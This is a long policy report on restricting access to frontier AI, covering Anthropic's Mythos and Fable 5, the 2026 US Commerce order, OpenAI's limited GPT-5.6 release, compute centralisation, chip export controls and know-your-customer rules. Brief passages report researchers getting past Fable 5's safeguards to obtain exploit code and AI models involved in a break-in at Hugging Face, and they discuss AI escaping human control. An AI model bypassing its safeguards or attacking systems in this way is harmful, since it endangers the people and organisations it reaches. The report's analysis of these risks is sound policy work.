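Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often relies on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. But by the time of the update, Anthropic had reported only an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because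 they could not keep up.

Nearly five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and counted 26,153 findings, of which the ledger listed 202 as fixed (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

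VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest, but Garrity worked from Anthropic's published records. The count also excludes repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products, and many of the 26,153 findings were minor or unchecked. Even so, no one had yet dealt with most of what the model found in open-source software.

The wait matters because the head start was short. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, but less than three months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to Mythos Preview.

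It is also unclear how much of the repair work required an exclusive model. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also complains that Anthropic asks people to trust figures without releasing the details.

 

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Kahn writes that several public models could spot many of the same flaws, but Mythos was unusually good at combining them into a working attack. If that is right, defenders could find many of the flaws with models that anyone can buy. Anthropic's May update supports this, reporting that business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The case for withholding Mythos would then depend more on how much it would help attackers than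 on how much it helped defenders.

Anthropic has since tried to extend the model's benefits to more people without giving them direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a suggested repair or an alert. The customer can't tell the model to write an attack. This protects far more people than limiting access to 200 partners, but they still depend on Anthropic to keep providing that protection. In October, Anthropic also opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its vetting.

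### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

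Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

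Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Lutnick's letter gave no technical details to contradict it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to reduce misuse, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

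### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power. The second concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from all countries.

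The main legal difficulty is that a person who uses a closed model receives its answers but not the model itself. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do this already.

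The department could argue that access amounts to export because foreign companies can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original program from it.

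The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggests that some individual answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's order named the models and did not mention any particular kind of answer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

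### How the government withdrew the order

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on rules for its current and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for government testing and research.

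Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked ordinary users' harmless programming requests more often. After the controls ended, Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on restoring it to other partners.

### Rival explanations of the order

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the order as a reluctant last resort. He said that a trusted partner had shown officials a serious danger, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding over a narrow weakness.

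Others suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and less than two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict a model. This makes it less likely that the order was purely a personal vendetta, although OpenAI received a request, not an order backed by criminal penalties.

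The two sides disagree about what happened before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5. 9to5Mac relays an Axios report that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. A public process would have left a record that settled this. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether officials used the power for security or revenge.

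### What a government can do to a closed model

One letter took a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. No government could withdraw GLM-5.3 that way, because people already have copies. If a closed model turned out to help terrorists make a biological weapon, withdrawing it that quickly could save many lives.

But the government did not have to show a danger of that size. It published no standard, held no hearing and needed no independent assessment before acting. A government with the same power could cut off a rival country, a critical newspaper or a company that had refused it a favour. Anthropic had called for a transparent process set out in law, and objected that the government's process was not one.

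European lawmakers called America's power to recall models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed AI of its own. Kahn reports that many American companies also became more interested in open models. An arbitrary recall can undermine the security policy behind it by driving customers to models that nobody can recall.

### OpenAI's launch to partners known to the government

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

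OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The model had not reached the most serious level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety policy. In tests on two browsers, it found flaws but did not build a complete attack on its own.

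Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Park (2026), in *The Federal Gate*, reports that there were about 20 unnamed partners and quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, after further government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything, saying "no such permission is required or granted".

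The delay lasted only 13 days, so the public lost little. The informality is more worrying, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse, and a customer left off the list has no formal decision to challenge. Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. One startup founder warned that companies might learn to game whatever tests the rules relied on.

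OpenAI took a narrower approach with its next major model, Astra, which it said had reached its "critical" level for hacking. It planned to release the model broadly and at first limit only the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the safeguards hold, this gives the selected users a much smaller advantage over everyone else than withholding the whole model does.

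### The gap between insiders and everyone else

The AI forecaster Eli Lifland argues that internal use of a withheld model widens the gap between the models insiders have and the ones other people know about. Society then gets less warning of what AI can do, less chance to examine it and less time to adapt.

AI companies also use their models to build better ones, which can widen the gap. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could automate its own research this way and gain disproportionate power before outsiders noticed. Such exclusive access is also one route to an AI-enabled coup.

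By August, Anthropic staff were heavily using a model called "Model 2" for programming and generating data, though the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The improvement was smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos, and Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models that it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 shows that a company can benefit from a model nobody else has, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had secretly gained a large lead.

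Later reports suggest a larger gap. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since one of the OpenAI models responsible was unreleased.

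On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Developers rarely restrict themselves along with the public in this way. But the pause on releases, unlike the wait, has no fixed end, so the gap between the models Anthropic can use and those the public can use could still grow.

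The August framework may do something similar. Nolan relays a report that companies would have to limit their own employees' access to a model while the government reviewed it. That would stop a company from gaining an advantage during the review, but it would give the government almost exclusive access to the model for up to 30 days.

Whether selective access concentrates power depends partly on the alternative. Project Glasswing gave a few organisations an advantage over everyone else that they would not have had under a general release, but it also spread the capability to about 200 organisations in many countries instead of keeping Mythos Preview inside Anthropic. If a model is too dangerous to release, sharing it with a varied group of defenders concentrates power less than using it only internally. Stopping all use of the model would concentrate power even less, but the company would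 have to give up its own advantage.

### Restricting findings instead of models

A dispute in December concerned AI's discoveries rather than access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026).

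In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it would help criminals. But the NSA also breaks other people's codes, so it could gain from a weakness that stays secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), but she opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. A government can switch off a closed model, but it can't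 stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness, and a pause would also delay the researchers who might replace the broken codes.

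## Should advanced AI and its computing power be put in fewer hands?

Governments have trouble stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading by controlling models and discoveries, because people can copy both. Chips can't be copied over the internet, so many proposals focus on computing power instead. Some would have governments track or ration it. Others would merge the most advanced AI development into a single national or international project, or move the world's AI chips into guarded sites. Any of these could make misuse harder, but each would give someone control over a resource that everyone else needs.

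### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, partly because it is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023.

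Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and calculate their operations per second, and laws can set limits in those terms. Very few firms make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones in 2024, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the main type of data-centre chip.

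Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on one company, while the goods covered by nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still needs the uranium, while a stolen model has already been through training, the most expensive step, and can run on far fewer chips than training required.

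Compute controls are weakest against the people misuse policy mainly targets. The computing needed to reach a given capability falls every year, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing used for models like GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability spreads and to whom, but not whether it does. These controls have much more effect on companies or states that want to train leading models and run them on a large scale, which are also the kinds of organisation that could keep a powerful controller in check.

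The same work warns that central authority over large amounts of compute carries serious risks. Companies might capture the regulator and use the state's power for their own ends. Governments with centralised power have often suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and made poor economic decisions. An intruder could also hijack a remote off switch, and a register of everyone's computing would attract spies.

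As one safeguard, Sastry and colleagues propose regulating only industrial-scale AI computing. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to them could leave almost all computing unaffected. This would protect people's laptops and phones from intrusion. It would do less to limit concentrated power, because the regulated chips would be the ones that run the most advanced AI.

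### Who owns AI compute now

A few companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owns about a quarter of it, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share was falling. These estimates leave out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

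Owning chips is different from using them. The next table shows how much compute the leading American developers were using in December 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Estimated use, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
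| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | Its own data centres |

According to Epoch AI, no developer was close to having most of the world's compute, and the top developers together probably used less than half of it. Putting it all into one project would therefore be a large change. But OpenAI and Anthropic already depend on renting compute from other companies, and Google both rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that compute owners were using their position for political ends. Even without a formal project, the US government could reach more than two thirds of the world's AI compute by pressuring only five companies.

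### What a single Western project would change

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if one project replaced the several Western companies now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people are paid for. Merging these efforts into one project is the most discussed form of centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson present the paper as a rough research note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle AGI.

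A single project would face less pressure to neglect safety in order to beat its competitors. The benefit might be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety. Companies have reasons to expose faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

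The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute could give the United States a larger lead, and with it time to pause when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might respond by centralising its own efforts, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than competing companies. And if leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, they might find it politically difficult to pause, even if their lead gave them enough time.

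Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced and work more closely with the US government. It would also have no commercial reason to offer its best models to anyone else, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. Hidden loyalties would be harder to detect, as they are whenever access is exclusive.

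A government could try to prevent these dangers with rules that limit what the project may do with its money, or that require it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because separate companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a single project would share its models only as long as the policy lasted. They also ask what would make a project obey its checks and balances once it became enormously powerful.

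### Whether one project would be harder to rob

The main argument that a single project would reduce misuse is that criminals and hostile states would find it harder to steal the model. There would be fewer security systems for them to attack, and the project could draw on the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but doubt that this would necessarily mean fewer thefts. It would be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and earlier. If it grew very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

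A strong reply is that a thief has to succeed only once, so the security of several projects depends on the weakest. Suppose five projects have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Centralisation would make a theft more likely overall only if the single project were more than four times as likely to lose its model as each of the five.

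If the government can improve everyone's security enough to cut the risk for each of the five companies to 2%, the overall risk falls to just under 10%, about the same as for a single project with a 10% risk. These percentages are only illustrative, but Hadshar and Davidson's view depends heavily on the government being able and willing to secure every company to a high standard. They acknowledge that they are not security experts and that good enough protection might be possible only for a single project.

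The benefit may also depend on who the thief is. China has the means to attempt almost any theft, and a single American project would give it a stronger motive. Criminals and poorer states have fewer resources, so better defences are more likely to stop them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is more likely to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely than to keep them from China. Preventing that wider spread would still help reduce misuse.

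### Whether abuse of power is the greater danger

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They hold more firmly that nobody should be confident that centralising is good, and that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

People who are more worried about other catastrophes could reach the opposite conclusion from the same considerations. If AI might soon let a small group kill billions of people, or if AI systems might escape human control altogether, it could be worth accepting a greater risk of dictatorship to prevent that. Hadshar and Davidson admit that these dangers might outweigh the danger of people abusing power, though they doubt it. They haven't modelled the comparison, and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI,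 below 10%, is lower than many people's.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think AI developers are not on track to keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they call on governments to stop anyone, including a single project, from building it until somebody knows how to do so safely. Fear of losing control to AI is a reason to favor a single project only if that project would be more careful than several companies, which depends largely on whether it would slow the race with China or speed it up.

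The argument from misuse is stronger, because criminals would probably get hold of fewer models from one project than from several. But although capabilities tend to spread eventually, a few years in which the rest of the world has weaker AI could be enough for whoever controls the project to make that control permanent. A dictatorship with vastly superior AI might be as hard to undo as the catastrophe the project was meant to prevent.

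### Who could stop the controller

A single national project is one way to organise advanced AI. The main alternatives differ most in who could stop the people in charge if they abused their position.

| Design | Who has the most advanced AI | Who could stop the controller | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Courts, legislature, foreign states | Its leaders ignore the law, and nobody else has comparable AI |
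| Several regulated companies | Each company | Competitors and the government | One company gets far ahead, or the government takes it over |
| Coalition on the Intelsat model | A group of allied countries | The other founding members | The largest member seizes the data centres |
| Network of laboratories | Laboratories in several democracies | Laboratories elsewhere in the network | One stops sharing, or a central body gains control of all |
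| Treaty with monitored chips | Nobody develops anything stronger | The United States and China, each against the other | The two agree to use their control against everyone else |

#### Governments and companies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which the first AGI quickly leads to superintelligence and gives its builder a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. A private company would be the least likely to end up ruling, because its government could monitor it and take control by force. A government project would have no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply equipment for making chips, but these threats would have to work before the project pulled too far ahead.

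In the same analysis, Forethought nevertheless prefers a government project in this scenario, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. Forethought also expects that a government would intervene anyway, perhaps hastily and without involving its allies. Keeping several companies is therefore safer only if none gets too far ahead.

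Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to prevent that. The leading company could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best. The second rule would make it harder to hoard a capability, but it would also put copies of powerful models in more places, and thieves could target the place with the worst security.

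#### A coalition of countries

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is one precedent for sharing control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how its voting worked. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed it a veto. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed another 12.5% from its partners. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

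Under an agreement that took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a 40% cap on its vote, and the American company that had managed the satellite network began to hand over that role. This is encouraging evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up control as promised. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because owning most of the network never gave the United States the power to ignore its partners altogether.

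Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training leading models outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. To release a model's weights or change the values the AI is trained to follow, it would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block either decision.

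Voting rights would mean little if the United States could take over the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. The proposal therefore gives every founding member access to a switch that can shut the data centres down. It would also encrypt the models and divide the weights among the founders, if that proves technically possible. A government that controlled the buildings might still find a way to bypass the switches, and the founders could still abuse their position together. Countries outside the project that stopped training leading models would get cheap access, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have no comparable AI with which to enforce that promise.

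The proposal tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, but lists abuse of power as a disadvantage of such a project compared with regulated companies. This is compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about a single Western project. A coalition has more internal checks than a national project, but fewer independent centres of power than a competitive industry.

#### A network of laboratories

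In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning research, fears that licensing and restrictions on open models could leave dangerous power with whoever runs the few permitted laboratories. He proposes that several democracies fund independent non-profit laboratories to develop AI that can defend people against rogue AI systems, so that there is no single project to capture. The laboratories would share their progress with each other but keep much of it secret from everyone else. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

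If one of these democracies became a dictatorship, the laboratories in the others would have AI of similar strength to resist it. Coalition members who share one project don't have this protection, even if each has a vote, because they may lose everything if somebody captures the project. But every laboratory would have discoveries worth stealing, so the whole network could be as vulnerable as its least careful member. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to notice if the laboratories broke their own rules. Bengio also wants an umbrella organisation to coordinate the laboratories, set standards and perhaps pool their computing, and this organisation could become the single authority that the design is supposed to avoid.

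#### A treaty that gathers the chips

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would centralise control of chips and stop everyone from training stronger AI. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a little less than the leading open models of 2025 required, and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities at first, though Scher and colleagues hope that controls built into the chips will later reduce the number of inspections. Governments would ban research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

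If the treaty worked, no government or company would gain exclusive access to a new generation of models, and criminals couldn't get stronger AI because there would be none to steal. But the treaty's Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Each could investigate whether the other was cheating, and other countries would depend on that rivalry to protect them. If the two agreed to treat a third country unfairly, that country would have little chance of resisting, because they would control the monitored chips and could enforce the rules with sanctions. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they consider the present course more dangerous.

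*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes giving more of this authority to a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Whoever had custody of the chips would report their use to both a national agency and the international one. The participating countries and the international agency would agree on limits, which the agency could lower as algorithms improved. A separate agency might be fairer to smaller countries than a council of two superpowers, but it would still need those superpowers to enforce its decisions.

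### Chip export controls

Governments already use export controls on chips to shift power between countries. Amodei supports these controls because a shortage of advanced chips would make it harder for the Chinese government to build AI that could entrench its rule or dominate other countries.

Chinese companies' small share of the world's compute fits this argument, although heavy buying by American companies also reduced that share. Smuggling weakens the export controls but has not cancelled their effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, but closing the gap with the American companies would take millions.

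Export controls that deny AI chips to China also strengthen whoever keeps the chips. Manufacturers can't increase production quickly, so the chips China can't buy are probably easier for others to get, especially the American companies that already own most of them. The US government gains the power to decide which foreign buyers may have advanced compute. Export controls therefore reduce the danger of a foreign autocracy concentrating power, but increase the danger of a government or company at home doing so.

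The advantage could also fade. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China chips would encourage it to build a supply chain without the United States. During 2025, the Chinese company Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened its rules. China still has relatively little computing power, but more of it now comes from a supplier whose sales to China the United States can't simply stop.

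#### How Washington has used the power

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025, the Commerce Department sorted countries into tiers, giving trusted allies easy access to chips and setting quotas for many others (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). Within four months, it announced that it would rescind the system. In December 2025, the government allowed approved customers in China to buy Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than earlier rules had permitted, in return for a share of the revenue.

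Over the next six months, officials approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The 2026 EconoTimes article *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* describes the records behind this figure. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived. If most were H200s and all of them reached China, they could nearly double the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

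In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a regulation that restricts sales to outside data-centre companies in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. These are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The regulation aims to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely.

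The rule closes a gap, since a company that can't import a chip can often rent one abroad. But a Brazilian data centre may now need US permission to expand, even if it has no Chinese customers. These reversals suggest that access depends partly on what the American government wants at the time, including revenue and good relations with industry. A country that plans a data centre around American chips can't be sure that permission will last.

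#### What the controls miss

Gupta and Reddie criticise the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it. Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. Much weaker hardware can also have military uses. Ukraine's army runs small models on devices roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. Someone in China has compiled a dataset for training AI to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships.

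These examples are strong evidence against relying on chip controls to prevent AI-enabled weapons or misuse by small groups. They matter less to Amodei's main concern, because a state that wanted to automate its army, police and research would need AI on a vast scale, and the number of chips would matter even if each system were small. Some repression takes much less computing power, however. Gupta and Reddie point out that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America already import surveillance tools that don't use large language models.

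Gupta and Reddie's other objection is that the controls disadvantage small laboratories and poorer countries. Large companies can afford licences, secure buildings and compliance staff, while small laboratories often can't. Poorer countries that can't get enough chips to develop their own AI have to rent computing or use models from abroad, usually from the companies that the controls already favour. That leaves them exposed to decisions like the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

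## What do know-your-customer rules prevent, and whom do they expose?

Export controls can stop a customer from buying advanced chips, but that customer may still be able to rent them or use a model that someone else trained. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules address this gap by requiring providers to identify their customers before or while serving them. Banks have followed such rules for decades, and their experience is the best available evidence on what the rules catch and whom they harm.

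KYC works differently for compute and for models. A cloud company that rents out chips usually can't see what customers do with them, so it has to rely mostly on who the customers are. A company that runs a model can also examine their requests. The table compares the compute scheme that Egan and Heim (2023) proposed to the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* with the checks on Claude users described in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

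| | Renting compute: Egan and Heim's proposal | Using a model: Anthropic's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pass a check | Customers nearing the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 | Users of certain capabilities, and others selected by integrity, safety or compliance checks |
| What they hand over | Company records, plus the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and ID numbers of key staff and owners | A government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number |
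| Who holds it | The cloud company, which reports "high-risk" customers to the government | Persona Identities, an outside verification company |
| What the provider knows about the activity | The type and number of chips and the hours of use | The requests themselves |

### Renting compute

In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted to change this without banning Chinese customers, because a ban could push China to focus on its own supply. They also saw an advantage in renting chips, since a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't recall a chip that has left the country.

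The scheme would apply above a threshold measured in total operations, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours it bills. The suggested initial threshold was the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would affect only a few customers. The cloud company would keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks. It wouldn't need to look at customers' code or data.

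Some of the proposed signs of a "high-risk" customer concern conduct, such as unexplained funding or a request for far more compute than leading models use. Others concern association, such as having a director affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern. The government could therefore open a file on a start-up because one of its directors also teaches in Beijing, even if nobody suspects that director of wrongdoing.

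Like other compute controls, the scheme is better suited to detecting a foreign military or large company training a powerful model than to stopping small groups. Egan and Heim do not address the computing needed to run a model after training, so a criminal who rented enough chips to run GLM-5.3 for a day would fall far below the threshold.

#### The cloud rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that went further, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would make American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, not just the largest, and ensure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In practice, a company would have to ask every customer for some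 information to find out which ones are foreign.

The rule would also allow two "special measures". The commerce secretary could restrict or prohibit the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of malicious activity, or of people in an entire country if a significant number of people there were misusing American cloud services. The same identity checks would support both measures, although most people affected by a countrywide ban would have done nothing wrong.

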